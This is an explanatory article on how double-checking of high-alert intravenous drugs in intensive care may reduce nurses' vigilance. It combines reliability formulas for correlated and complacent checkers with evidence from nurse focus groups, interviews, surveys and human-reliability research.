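# How double-checking by colleagues can lower nurses' vigilance when giving drugs in intensive care

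## What is a double check, and how much protection should it add?

In a double check, two people verify the drug, its dose and the patient before one of them gives the drug. Many hospitals require this for injected medicines that can do serious harm. Intensive care units use many of these medicines, and one patient may have several infusions running at once. Double checks are meant to prevent medication administration errors, which occur when staff depart from the prescription, the preparation instructions or hospital policy when giving a drug.

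The idea of double-checking comes from engineering. A designer who worries that a pump will fail installs a second one, because both pumps are far less likely to fail together than one is to fail. Safety researchers use the term human redundancy when an organisation gives the same safety task to more than one person so that one can catch what another misses. But nurses know that a colleague will also check, which might make the danger seem smaller and their own checking less careful. If this effect is large enough, a second check adds much less protection than the engineering comparison suggests, and it could even leave the patient less safe than one careful nurse would.

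### One infusion, from order to patient

Suppose a doctor in intensive care prescribes heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting, as a continuous infusion at 18 units per kilogram per hour. For a patient who weighs 80 kilograms, that is 1,440 units an hour. Pharmacy staff review the order and dispense the drug, either by sending up a ready-mixed bag or by keeping the unit's own cupboard stocked. To prepare the infusion, a nurse takes a bag from the cupboard, or adds heparin from a vial to a diluent (the fluid that thins it), labels it and works out how fast it must run. A bag with 25,000 units in 250 millilitres contains 100 units per millilitre, so the right rate is 14.4 millilitres an hour. To give it, the nurse confirms who the patient is, connects the line to the correct port, programs the pump, starts it and signs the record. Hours later, somebody changes the rate after a blood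 test, or hangs a new bag, and repeats part of the sequence.

If the nurse mistakes that bag for a weaker one the unit also stocks, with the same 25,000 units in 500 millilitres, they will calculate a rate of 28.8 millilitres an hour. The patient will then get the right drug at twice the intended dose.

Dispensing is the pharmacy's step and has its own checks. Nurses can judge only the result, by checking whether the bag in hand matches the order, so their cross-checks fall mostly at preparation and administration. Hospital documents are sometimes unclear about this. WVU Medicine (2019), a hospital system in West Virginia, tells critical care staff that two clinicians must separately check each component of "prescribing, dispensing and verifying" certain drugs.

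The drugs in question are high-risk (many hospitals say "high-alert"), meaning that a mistake with them is especially likely to cause serious harm. WVU Medicine's list includes insulin, intravenous heparin, concentrated potassium, strong salt solutions, and opioids that patients dose themselves through a pump. Hospital policies differ a good deal on how much further the requirement should reach. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Lyons and colleagues, 2018) compared 16 hospital organisations (trusts) in the English health service, most of which included critical care in the study. One trust required staff to double-check every stage from the cupboard to the bedside, though its staff acknowledged that this was not always practical. Two others let a nurse give infusions alone, except with controlled drugs, with specified high-risk drugs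 and in particular situations.

At another of the 16 trusts, the people responsible for the policy meant the second signature to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. The nurses in the discussion group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. In the heparin case, that misunderstanding would mean that only the first nurse looks at the figure of 28.8. Only one trust had written a detailed appendix on what an independent check involves.

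Italian neonatal units vary just as widely. In the survey *Medical error in neonatal units*, 30 of 89 units had a second nurse check the preparation of every drug, and 34 had one check only the high-alert drugs. One unit had a pharmacist do the check, and 24 had no second check at preparation.

### Independent, primed and single checks

Nurses learn to verify "five rights" before giving any drug: the right patient, the right drug, the right dose, the right route and the right time. In a single check, one nurse does this alone and gives the drug. In a double check, the nurse who prepares and checks the drug is the first checker, and a colleague who then verifies it is the second checker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, that the term "double check" covers quite different behaviour, and that a record of a completed second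 check is little evidence of how well it was done.

In an independent double check, each person verifies everything separately, without hearing what the other found or expects. *Performing an Independent Double-Check by Visual Verification*, a poster from Shared Health, the health authority of the Canadian province of Manitoba, tells staff to do all the calculations without looking at their colleague's, then see whether they match. For the heparin infusion, the second nurse would read the order and the bag, calculate 14.4, and only then look at the pump.

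A double check is primed when one person tells the other something that can shape the result. A colleague who is asked "Heparin at 28.8, all right?" looks for 28.8, which is what the pump shows. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the American non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is 5 units of insulin and asks for a check. *Independent double checks*, a poster from Western Australia's health department (WA Health), suggests asking the colleague to confirm that the drug and the dose or rate are correct for the patient, without naming the drug or giving a number.

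*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) reviews the terms that nuclear and other high-hazard operators use for two kinds of check. In "independent verification", one person confirms the state of a component at a different time and at a distance from whoever set it. In "peer checking", two people stand together before and during an action so that one can keep the other from making a slip. Much of what wards record as an independent double check looks more like peer checking, and Zhao and colleagues note that nurses often don't do it independently. Peer checking is useful, but the protection it adds can't be calculated in the same way.

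A double check must also cover the right items. Checking the five rights against the label might not reveal the heparin error, because the drug, patient, route and time are all correct and the order states a correct dose. The mistake is in converting that dose to a pump rate. ISMP's list for infusions therefore goes beyond the five rights to include the diluent and its volume, the pump settings, and whether the line runs to the correct port and pump channel. It also includes questions that require thought, such as whether the drug fits the diagnosis. ISMP recommends a few well-placed checks rather than one for every high-alert drug, reasoning that staff who lack the time for a proper check will do a poor one.

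### Vigilance, perceived risk and complacency

Vigilance is sustained attention to a possible error that seldom occurs, and it is hard because the error is rare. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft handbook on human error in which Swain and Guttmann compared a control-room operator with an inspector on a production line with very few bad units. Such an inspector expects every unit to be good and frequently misses the occasional bad one. Psychologists have since found that people who search images for rare targets also frequently miss them. In breast screening, for example, three to five cases in a thousand contain a cancer, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024).

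Perceived risk is how likely and how serious the checker believes an error to be. It changes with circumstances, often sensibly. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, saw no need to repeat the whole procedure for a dose unchanged over three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Most of the time that nurse would be correct, but the reasoning fails if the bag is different even though the order is unchanged.

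Complacency is checking less often or less carefully because one assumes that things are probably right. It differs from fatigue or haste, in which a nurse may be trying hard and still miss something. The worry about double checks is that a colleague's check lowers perceived risk, which can make the nurse complacent and less vigilant, and so less likely to find the errors that are there. Low perceived risk can also lead a nurse to skip the second check altogether, and Zhao and colleagues list it among the reasons for non-compliance. That is a separate problem, because vigilance could still drop on a ward with perfect compliance.

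### The case for a second pair of eyes

The share of errors present that a checker finds is the checker's detection rate; write it as $d$. One nurse misses a share $1-d$. If a colleague with the same detection rate checks the same doses, and the two miss errors independently of each other, both miss a given error with probability $(1-d)^2$. The pair then finds

$$1-(1-d)^2.$$

If each nurse finds 80% of errors ($d = 0.8$), two nurses checking independently find 96%. Cymek does the same calculation for inspectors who each find 70%, so that two find 91% and three find 97.3%. If 100 of 1,000 infusions contain an error, one nurse would miss 20 of the faulty infusions and two independent nurses would miss 4.

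ISMP makes a similar calculation with a figure from published studies. If an independent double check can detect up to 95% of errors, it can cut an error rate of 10% to as little as 0.5%. The 95% figure is open to some doubt, because both of the 95% results in ISMP's list come from checks on dispensing and pharmacy orders. Several other studies on the list, including nurse simulations, found much lower rates.

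The formula also assumes that an error will be stopped if one nurse notices it. That may not happen on a ward, because one of the common failures ISMP lists is a colleague who senses a possible error but lets the other nurse talk her out of it, so the drug is given anyway. Giving both nurses the same detection rate is a simplification too, since people are better at spotting others' mistakes than their own. Two further assumptions weaken the 96% figure more than either of these: that the nurses' misses are unrelated, and that each nurse checks as carefully as she would alone.

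### When both nurses miss the same error

ISMP distinguishes errors by where they begin. An endogenous error starts with one person, as a random slip such as a miscalculated dose. An independent check should catch it, because a second nurse who does the calculation afresh will rarely make the same slip. An exogenous error comes from something in the surroundings, such as a confusing label, a badly designed package or an unclear order. A second nurse who reads the same label can easily misread it in the same way, even if she works separately. The heparin error could be either kind. It is endogenous if the nurse simply had the wrong strength in mind. If the two bags look alike and hang side by side, it is exogenous, and the colleague could make the same mistake.

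Swain and Guttmann illustrate the same point with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures from top to bottom, then immediately adds it again the same way, will probably repeat any mistake. Adding upwards the second time helps, and waiting a day helps more. But the taxpayer may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8 every time, and will probably misinterpret an ambiguous instruction on the form in the same way each time.

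A single number can express the overlap. Let $m = 1-d$ be the share of errors that each nurse misses, and let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the second nurse misses whatever the first missed). The probability that both miss an error is

$$m^2 + r\,m\,(1-m).$$

If $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.08, so both nurses miss 12% of errors and the pair finds 88%. Dividing the formula by $m$ gives the probability that the second nurse misses an error the first has already missed, which is $m + r(1-m)$. In this example it is 60%, compared with 20% if the two nurses' misses were unrelated.

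The nuclear industry has used this formula, in different notation, for more than forty years. THERP, the method in the NRC handbook, sorts the dependence between two human actions into five levels. Yang and Park (2026) showed in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five levels use one equation with a different weight in each, and that this weight corresponds to $r$. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to the handbook's "high dependence" level.

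Swain and Guttmann thought complete independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". They advised analysts to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time and space, and when the people are similar in status, training and responsibility. Two intensive-care nurses at one bed fit that description rather well. The handbook counts no added protection from the second person when two plant inspectors walk round together without a checklist.

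None of this establishes $r$ for nurses, so 0.5 is only a plausible guess. Yang and Park stress that the handbook's values were assumptions, and its writers asked for them to be revised once data existed. Yang and Park's own first estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100%. They are based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials per pair of actions. They also concern successive steps in one procedure, with nobody checking a colleague's work.

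### When each nurse looks less carefully

Complacency lowers $d$, the share of errors each nurse finds, whereas correlation between their misses does not. Suppose that each nurse would find 80% of errors when working alone but finds only 60% when counting on the other. If their misses are still unrelated, the pair finds $1 - 0.4^2$, or 84%, which is four percentage points more than one nurse working alone.

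The two weaknesses together remove the gain from double-checking. With $m = 0.4$ and $r = 0.5$, both nurses miss a share $0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28$ of errors, so the pair finds 72%. Of the 100 faulty infusions in the earlier thousand, 28 reach the patient, compared with 20 when one nurse checks and knows that no one else will. The table shows the same calculation for each of the handbook's levels of dependence.

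| Dependence between the nurses' misses | $r$ | Pair finds, if each nurse still finds 80% | Pair finds, if each nurse drops to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 96% | 84% |
| Low | 0.05 | 95% | 83% |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 94% | 81% |
| High | 0.5 | 88% | 72% |
| Complete | 1 | 80% | 60% |

These inputs are illustrative round numbers. The real rates are disputed. One randomised simulation, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, measured rates of 66.3% for nurses checking alone and 77.7% for independent pairs. The table shows that correlation alone can remove the benefit of a second checker, but a pair can do worse than one nurse only if at least one of them makes less effort.

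How far must it fall? Call the reduced detection rate $x$. Without correlation, the pair merely equals one nurse when $1-(1-x)^2 = d$, which gives

$$x = 1-\sqrt{1-d}.$$

For $d = 0.8$, the break-even detection rate is about 55%, so each nurse would have to lose nearly a third of her usual detection before the second check added nothing. Very good checkers can lose less. A nurse who finds 90% of errors alone breaks even at 68%, a loss of about a quarter. Correlation raises the threshold, so with $r = 0.5$ and $d = 0.8$, the pair is no better than one nurse working alone when each finds 69%.

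*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed that losses of that size can follow from ordinary self-interest, without gross negligence. In its model, several people watch independently for the same error, and each suffers a penalty if nobody finds it. Watching takes effort, and the lower a person's chance of missing the error, the more effort it takes. When another watcher joins, the team is less likely to miss the error if everyone keeps up the same effort, so each person's best response is to watch a little less. Each person's miss rate therefore always rises with the size of the team. The team becomes safer only if the effort saved by further slackening shrinks fast enough as people slacken (formally, if the elasticity of marginal cost with respect to the miss rate exceeds 1).

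In the borderline case, each halving of a checker's misses takes the same extra effort. The elasticity is then exactly 1, and the team misses the same share of errors whatever its size. A nurse who would find 80% of errors alone finds 55% as one of an evenly matched pair, which is again the break-even figure. Cheng's model describes a ward poorly, because its watchers care only about a penalty and their own effort, while most nurses also care about the patient. But it does show that reasonable-looking behaviour can lead to the break-even point.

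The result also depends on which nurse checks less carefully. The break-even calculation assumes that both do. If the first checker still finds 80% of errors, the second finds only 60%, and their misses are unrelated, the pair finds 92%. Even if the second checker signs without looking, the total stays at 80%, unless she talks her colleague out of a correct suspicion. Otherwise, a double check does worse than a single one only if the nurse who prepares the drug checks less carefully because she knows a colleague will check it after her.

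## What do intensive-care nurses say a colleague's check does to their attention?

The most direct evidence from intensive care comes from *Identifying barriers and enablers for a robust independent second check of medication* (Milic, Cameron and Jones, 2023), which reports four focus groups with 29 critical-care nurses at one English hospital trust. Several of these nurses described checks that became less thorough because a colleague was involved. Nearly all of them were talking about the second checker, though, and the comparison with a single check depends mainly on the first checker.

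### Four conversations at one trust

Drug checking in critical care had long been on the trust's risk register, and the researchers wanted to know what stopped nurses from doing a proper independent second check. Two pharmacists from the critical care team ran the groups over six weeks, on days when nurses came in for update training. Each group had six to eight members and met for 16 to 19 minutes. Twenty-two of the nurses were band 5, the starting grade for newly registered nurses in the English health service, and seven were band 6, the next grade up.

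The pharmacists worked loosely from a list of ten questions. These covered what nurses did as first checker, whether they did anything differently as second checker, and whether the check changed with a senior colleague, a familiar drug or a sicker patient. None was about checking alone, but one nurse said that with a single check "I would be a lot more vigilant", because the only person signing for a drug will make sure it is right.

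This remark is the clearest support in the study for the idea that a colleague's check lowers a nurse's own vigilance, but it is only one nurse's guess about how they would behave under a different rule. Milic and colleagues go further, suggesting that when two people share a check, each may rely on the other to do it in full, so that neither does. This is their own explanation, and they quote no nurse who admitted to preparing a drug carelessly because a colleague would check it afterwards.

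Nurses were more open about what they did as second checker. One said, "I would not question the dose too much if it is not my patient." The researchers had the impression that nurses saw the second checker as someone who confirms a few facts and leaves the full check to the nurse at the bedside.

Another nurse said that a second checker who doesn't sign does not feel "the gravity of the responsibility". The unit's electronic system lets one person log in, give the drug and record it without prompting a colleague to sign. Milic and colleagues think a second login might change how nurses see their role, but they know of no evidence that it would improve the check.

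### Propofol, expiry dates and senior colleagues

Much of the conversation was about drugs that intensive-care nurses give all day. One nurse said it was a given that a patient would be on about five standard infusions, including Actrapid (a brand of insulin), fentanyl (an opioid painkiller) and propofol (a sedative). Nurses on these units have a "buddy" whose patients' drugs they check throughout the shift, so each already knows the other's patients and their allergies. In what is known as a primed double check, the nurse preparing the drugs announces another propofol and fentanyl, and the buddy says OK with hardly any checking.

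A routine drug can still do harm. Propofol comes in 1% and 2% strengths, so a nurse could pick the wrong one, as in the heparin error. Milic and colleagues noticed that the nurses said little about this kind of mistake.

The nurses did insist on checking the expiry date, which surprised the researchers. They described an unwritten rule that both people confirm the year aloud. In one nurse's example, a colleague whose patient's blood pressure has dropped comes out with a bag of Plasmalyte, a salt solution for drips, and asks a passing nurse with full hands to check it. The passing nurse answers "yeh, yeh, 2021". The date is quick to read and easy to agree on, and saying it aloud can make both nurses feel that a check has taken place.

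Nurses said they checked more fully when a drug was unfamiliar or needed a calculation, because they thought an error more likely. If they do behave this way, they pay more attention roughly where the risk is higher, but Milic and colleagues point out that observation suggests otherwise. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014) watched nurses in a British children's hospital, including its two intensive care units, and found that a second nurse independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. This was the lowest rate for any step they observed, and Zhao and colleagues note that 11 of the 15 steps reached 90%. Both findings could be true, since nurses may well feel more careful about a drug that needs a calculation, and look at it for longer, without doing the calculation themselves.

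Junior nurses apparently believed that an experienced colleague was unlikely to have made a mistake and so did not need a full check. One participant described showing a drug to a new nurse, already stressed by the workload, who answered "yup, yup" without looking at the prescription. More encouragingly, the participant noticed the poor check and asked whether she wanted to look at it. Participants also thought senior nurses were better at spotting errors because they had seen more things go wrong. By these accounts, a double check is weakest when the senior nurse prepares the drug and the junior one verifies it, and stronger when they swap roles.

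### When nobody is free to check

The nurses complained less about complacency than about side rooms, the single rooms off the main ward where staff often isolate patients with infections. They agreed that these rooms were the biggest barrier to double-checking. A nurse there can't stop a passing colleague, as one in an open bay can, and has to use the window or telephone to get help. One participant described banging on the glass for attention. Another prepared the bedtime drugs early and had a colleague check them all at once, which breaks the trust's policy. If a doctor then changes the prescription, the colleague will have checked the drugs against an outdated order.

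Timing was a problem too. The local prescribing system schedules morning drugs for 6 a.m., at the end of the night shift, when a nurse may have five or six intravenous drugs to give. The other nurses are equally busy, so few are free to check. In emergencies the check may come after the drug. Staff about to put a breathing tube into a patient don't wait for a colleague to check the rocuronium, which paralyses the muscles. One nurse said that they show each other the vials afterwards. Milic and colleagues worry that nurses who get used to such exceptions may make them when there is no emergency.

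These obstacles affect whether a second check happens and how rushed it is. They explain little about how nurses use their attention when a colleague is available, and a hospital could remove all of them and still have second checkers who say "yup, yup".

### A familiar drug or a trusted colleague

Nurses in the focus groups gave two different reasons for thinking an error unlikely. One was that the patient had been on propofol for days and nothing had gone wrong. The other was that a colleague had already checked or was about to. Either can lead to a hurried check, and the two would look much the same to an observer. But only the second depends on how many people are checking, because a nurse working alone would also hurry over her fifth propofol syringe of the day.

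How much the second nurse adds depends on why the nurses are less vigilant. In the earlier example, she added only four percentage points because each nurse, counting on the other, found 60% of errors instead of 80%. If they find 60% because the drug is familiar, either of them working alone would also find only 60%, so the second nurse adds 24 points. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, she adds 12 points. A manager who sees a perfunctory propofol check and concludes that double-checking breeds complacency could therefore remove the second nurse from infusions where she still helps.

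The table sorts what the nurses in Milic and colleagues' groups said.

| What nurses described | Why an error seemed unlikely, or not theirs to find | Whose check it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A buddy says OK to another propofol and fentanyl | Mainly the familiar drug, partly the familiar colleague | Second checker |
| A fuller check when the drug needs a calculation | The drug (here it makes an error seem more likely) | Second checker |
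| Not questioning the dose of someone else's patient | The colleague | Second checker |
| Less scrutiny of a senior nurse's work | The colleague | Second checker |
| "A lot more vigilant" as the only one signing | The colleague | The nurse giving the drug |

The remark about someone else's patient doesn't fit the table neatly. A nurse might think an error quite likely and still feel that finding it is the other nurse's job. This diffusion of responsibility can make a check less careful without changing perceived risk. The nurse who would be more vigilant alone may have been referring to risk or to responsibility, since being the only one to sign makes a person both more exposed and more answerable.

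### Why nurses leave the second check out

Ten of the 14 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review looked at why nurses do or don't follow double-checking rules. Some reasons are the practical ones the English nurses gave, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available. Others concern risk. Nurses ask for a second check less often when they know the drug or the patient well, and more often when the drug seems dangerous or the calculation is hard.

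The fullest account is a Dutch study by van Stralen, van Eikenhorst and colleagues, *Evaluating deviations and considerations in daily practice when double-checking high-risk medication administration*, which covered 77 nurses on ten adult wards, including intensive care. The rules required a second check for high-risk drugs, but nurses informally judged whether it was worth doing. They were less inclined to ask for one if they had given the drug often or recently, and more inclined if the patient had several illnesses or the pump needed complicated changes. Gill and colleagues (2012) heard similar things in focus groups with 24 nurses at an Australian children's hospital, some from its intensive care unit. Those nurses said they were more careful to double-check controlled drugs, blood products and anything for a younger child.

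Most of this is about the drug and the patient, and would apply to a nurse who worked alone, but some of it is about trust in colleagues. The nurses in Gill's groups were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurses involved, and Zhao and colleagues report that the Dutch nurses sometimes skipped the check when they felt sure of their own and their colleagues' accuracy. But trusting a colleague's competence differs from counting on a colleague's check. If a nurse skips the second check because her colleague is good at the job, she has judged that one careful person is enough, which doesn't necessarily mean that expecting a second check made her less careful.

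Less experienced nurses in the Dutch study were more inclined to ask for a second check. In an Australian children's hospital, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed that nurses with under two years' experience were more likely to do double checks that the policy left optional. But junior nurses in the English focus groups seemed to check a senior colleague's work less thoroughly. New nurses may ask for help more often than experienced ones and also be less willing to doubt the answer.

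A nurse who prepares a drug expecting a second check, then can't find anyone to do it, may have checked less carefully than if she had planned to work alone and known she was the only safeguard. If counting on a colleague does lower her detection rate to 60%, an error then has only a 60% chance of being caught. These studies didn't measure how often this happens, but it seems likely in side rooms and during the 6 a.m. rush.

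### Errors that got past a check

Accounts of real errors show how nurses may trust a colleague when something is wrong. For *Understanding the causes of intravenous medication administration errors in hospitals*, Keers, Williams and colleagues (2015) interviewed 20 nurses at two teaching hospitals in north-west England about 21 intravenous errors they had been involved in. All but one of the errors had reached the patient. The interviews lasted 26 to 60 minutes, considerably longer than the focus groups, and the interviewer took each nurse through one particular event instead of asking about checking in general. The errors happened on wards and in operating theatres, not in intensive care.

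Seventeen of the 20 nurses said that a failure in checking had contributed. That figure includes lapses in a nurse's own check as well as in the double check, but some of the accounts are very close to what the intensive-care nurses described. A nurse in her first years after qualifying said that people on her busy ward had got into the habit of checking only the drug's name and expiry date. Until the incident she was describing, if a sister (a senior ward nurse) asked her to check something, she would "check it by the look of it", assuming that "she'll have done it right". Other junior nurses accepted a senior colleague's decision even when they doubted that the prescription was safe.

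One interview does concern the nurse giving the drug. He could not read a prescription for a patient with meningitis, and hospital policy required him to have the doctor rewrite it. He knew which antibiotic doctors normally use for meningitis, showed the drug to a colleague he trusted "implicitly", and gave it. It was the wrong drug. He seems to have relied on the colleague's agreement instead of asking the doctor to rewrite the prescription. But the patient also needed treatment quickly, and the nurse expected "grief" from the prescriber for asking, so it's hard to tell how much the colleague's agreement influenced him.

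Familiarity can also reduce attention on its own. A nurse with more than ten years' experience gave a regular patient a drug that nobody had ordered. She had known the patient for years, had given her that drug before, and didn't concentrate on the prescription.

Keers and colleagues also found that some wards split the checking between two nurses, so no drug had a complete check from both. These wards nominally double-checked every drug, but in the earlier calculation this amounts to a single check, because neither nurse checked the other's part. Most of the nurses were unsure what the checking policy required, or gave conflicting accounts of it.

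Because every interview started from an error, the study can't show how often this kind of trust does harm. Junior nurses may approve a senior colleague's work every day without checking it closely, and on most days the work will be correct. People who have made a mistake also look for reasons afterwards, and a hurried check is an easy reason to find.

### An extra bedside check in Amsterdam

A second check also affects the attention of the colleague who does it. When the Dutch health inspectorate and quality bodies required hospitals to add a double check at the bedside, the intensive-care staff of VU University Medical Center in Amsterdam already did one at preparation. They doubted the new check would work as well as expected and feared it would disrupt other care. Winterwerp, an intensive-care nurse there, and van Galen, a nursing manager, measured the extra work over four eight-hour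 shifts with 9 to 12 patients on the unit. Their one-page report is in the conference abstract collection *ESICM LIVES 2016* (Sivakumar, Taccone and colleagues, 2016).

The time was less of a burden than the nurses had feared. The bedside check took about a minute and a half per patient, on top of two minutes for the check at preparation. But it caused more interruptions, adding 27 to the 15 from the check at preparation. A colleague could check several drugs in one visit at preparation, but at the bedside the nurses gave only one or two at a time and had to call somebody over for each round.

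Winterwerp and van Galen argue that each interruption disturbs a nurse's concentration and could put patients at risk. This is plausible, since the nurses in Keers's study blamed interruptions and distractions for 11 of their 21 errors. But interruption is a separate problem from complacency. The Amsterdam team did not measure errors or attention, and the people counting the interruptions belonged to a unit that had been sceptical from the start. Their figures show that double-checking causes interruptions, which the reliability formula leaves out, but not how many errors those interruptions cause.

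### What cancer nurses believe about the check

Interviews and focus groups can't show how common a view is. For *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed every qualified nurse on the cancer wards and outpatient units of three Swiss hospitals, and 274 of 389 replied. Like intensive-care nurses, cancer nurses give dangerous drugs every day, and all three hospitals required a double check for chemotherapy. Respondents rated 41 statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three points as agreement.

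| Statement (shortened) | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I find it reassuring that a co-worker will check dangerous drugs I prepared | 95% |
| I notice when I am inattentive | 95% |
| Threats to patients would increase considerably without the double check | 80% |
| I am particularly vigilant when a drug requires a double check, because it must be dangerous | 66% |
| Responsibility is shared with the double check | 49% |
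| Two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double check | 45% |
| Some colleagues rely too much on the second person | 30% |
| In everyday practice the double check is often superficial | 28% |
| The double check gives a false sense of safety | 18% |
| I sometimes rely too much on the second person | 15% |
| We make too many checks | 7% |

Nurses can evidently think highly of the double check and still know its faults. More than a quarter thought it was often superficial, and nearly half sensed that the two nurses' errors overlap, which is the correlation that weakens the reliability formula. Yet only 7% wanted fewer checks. Schwappach and colleagues had expected nurses with more experience, or more hours at the bedside, to be more sceptical, but found no difference. One possible reason is that nurses remember the errors a colleague caught but never hear about most of those that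 both of them missed.

Two of the survey's statements deal with the first checker and add information missing from the focus groups. Almost every nurse found it reassuring that a colleague would check dangerous drugs she had prepared. Feeling reassured is close to perceiving less risk, but a nurse can be glad of the backup and still check thoroughly. Only 15%, about 40 nurses, said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, which could make two checkers worse than one.

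The gap between the 30% of nurses who saw over-reliance in colleagues and the 15% who reported it in themselves doesn't have to mean that nurses are franker about others, so it isn't a reason to give the 30% figure more weight. In a unit of 20 nurses where three rely too much on the second person, all 20 could truthfully say that some colleagues do. If 15% is about right, one might expect more than 30% to have noticed, unless over-reliance is hard to see. It may well be, when the only outward sign is a shorter look at a label.

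For the 66% who said they were particularly vigilant, the rule marks a drug as dangerous, so it raises perceived risk instead of lowering it. Requiring a double check could therefore make the first nurse more careful, at least while the requirement is unusual enough to stand out. It may have less effect in an intensive care unit where the same few infusions need a second check all day, and the nurse who announced another propofol and fentanyl gave no sign of taking the check as a warning. Schwappach and colleagues didn't ask whether the effect wears off.

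O'Connell and colleagues surveyed nurses at a hospital before and after it changed from double to single checking. The nurses objected strongly beforehand, but a year and a half after the change they welcomed single checking, felt more confident with it, and thought it made them more accountable. Their answers fit the view of the English nurse who expected to be more vigilant alone, and these nurses had worked both ways. But they were reporting how they felt, and feeling accountable may lead a nurse to look harder or only to worry more.

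### How far nurses' own accounts can go

Milic and colleagues acknowledge that they were new to qualitative research, recruited whoever came to the update days, and reached 7% of the trust's critical-care nurses. They meant the study to explain practice at that trust, not elsewhere. The groups lasted 69 minutes in total, or less than two and a half minutes per nurse even if the pharmacists had said nothing. Milic and colleagues judged that no new themes were emerging by the end, but in so little time a group can name a problem without discussing it in depth. The pharmacists who asked the questions also investigate drug incidents at the trust, so nurses had good reason to be careful about what they admitted.

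Nurses had little to gain from telling these particular pharmacists that they don't question the dose for a colleague's patient, so their admissions are fairly believable. The remark about being more vigilant alone is weaker evidence, because it puts the speaker in a good light and most people would like to believe it of themselves.

Nurses may not notice their own complacency. A nurse who has stopped expecting errors doesn't feel that they are looking less carefully; the drug simply seems fine. The 95% of Swiss nurses who said they notice when they are inattentive can only have been counting the times they noticed. Few first checkers admit to slackening, but that is poor evidence that the rest don't. Those who do admit it can't say how much their detection rate falls, which is what matters for the break-even calculation.

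No published intensive-care study appears to have measured nurses' attention or perceived risk with one checker and with two. Such a study looks feasible, because researchers have already used eye-tracking to study intensive-care nurses as they read syringe labels and did safety checks at handover. A useful experiment would have the same nurses prepare the same drugs, sometimes knowing that a colleague would check their work and sometimes knowing that nobody would. It would record how long they looked at the order, the label and the pump, and how likely they thought an error was. Including both everyday infusions and unfamiliar drugs would show how much of any hurry was due to expecting a colleague's check and how much to familiarity with the drug.

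## Why would a second checker make the first less careful?

A nurse preparing a heparin infusion might check it less carefully because she expects a colleague to catch any mistake. She might also do so for reasons unrelated to the colleague, such as habit or not having seen a wrong dose for months. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have run experiments that help to separate these causes, mostly with students who monitored a simulated machine or searched images for faults. When two people watch the same machine at the same time, each tends to check less than a person working alone. When one person checks after another, the first generally keeps up the effort, and the second cuts back only in some conditions.

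### Sharing the work and sharing the responsibility

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. People pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too, and clap more quietly in a group. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a Hospital + Healthcare article by researchers who tested nurses in a simulation, blames loafing for the failure of double checks to find more errors.

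Karau and Williams, two psychologists who reviewed the research on loafing in 1993, proposed that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to help produce a result they value. Loafing should therefore increase when a partner is good at the task, when both people do the same work, and when nobody can tell who contributed what. An ordinary double check comes close to meeting all three conditions. Nurses generally think their colleagues are competent, the second nurse repeats the first one's work, and a signature records that a nurse checked the drug but not how carefully.

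Suppose the patient's blood pressure starts to fall while the nurse is setting up the heparin. If nobody else were checking it, she would work out the pump rate again before starting the infusion. Because a colleague is coming to check it, she glances at the 28.8 on the pump and turns back to the monitor. She may be right about what the patient needs most, but she pays less attention to the infusion than she would without a second checker.

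Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less answerable for an outcome because others share the duty. It can cause loafing, which makes a nurse less likely to notice an error. It can also do harm when both nurses look carefully, because each may leave it to the other to question something odd. Suppose both notice that 28.8 is faster than the rate they usually see for heparin. The nurse who set the pump thinks her colleague would object if it mattered, and the colleague thinks the patient's own nurse must know the reason, so neither asks.

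### Habit, suggestion and seniority

People who repeat a task often enough stop attending to each step. An experienced nurse can read out a drug's name, dose and expiry date while thinking about something else, and still feel that the check is complete. Toft and Gooderham argue in *Involuntary automaticity* that heavy workloads, time pressure and stress make this more likely, and that the people affected believe they are concentrating.

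One example comes from radiotherapy. A patient's treatment plan included a wedge, a device that weakens part of the radiation beam, but nobody had entered it in the database that controls the machine, so the console displayed "OUT" for the wedge instead of "IN". Twelve radiographers, working in various pairs and reading their checks aloud, missed the error on 14 of the 15 planned treatments. The patient received 2.5 times the prescribed dose.

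Toft and Gooderham blame automatic checking, but nobody measured the radiographers' attention. After the first few treatments, each pair also had reason to think that earlier pairs had got it right. A lone radiographer who had stopped reading the display would have missed the word too. Automatic checking can explain why two people repeatedly miss the same thing, but not why a pair would do worse than one person.

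Priming depends on what one nurse tells the other. A colleague who has heard "Heparin at 28.8" might calculate 14.4 and assume that she has made a mistake. If she then recalculates with the weaker bag's strength of 50 units per millilitre, she gets 28.8 and accepts it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for what fits an expectation and discount what doesn't. It mainly affects the second checker, because the first has usually not heard a figure from anyone. But a nurse who takes over the infusion at the start of a shift can be told the wrong rate at handover, which primes her first check too.

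Seniority affects how likely a nurse thinks a colleague is to be wrong and how awkward it would be to say so. A junior nurse who calculates a rate of 14.4 may keep quiet if a senior colleague has set the pump to 28.8. Nurses told Milic and colleagues that junior second checkers defer in this way. A junior first checker might also prepare a drug less carefully if she expects the senior nurse to catch any mistakes.

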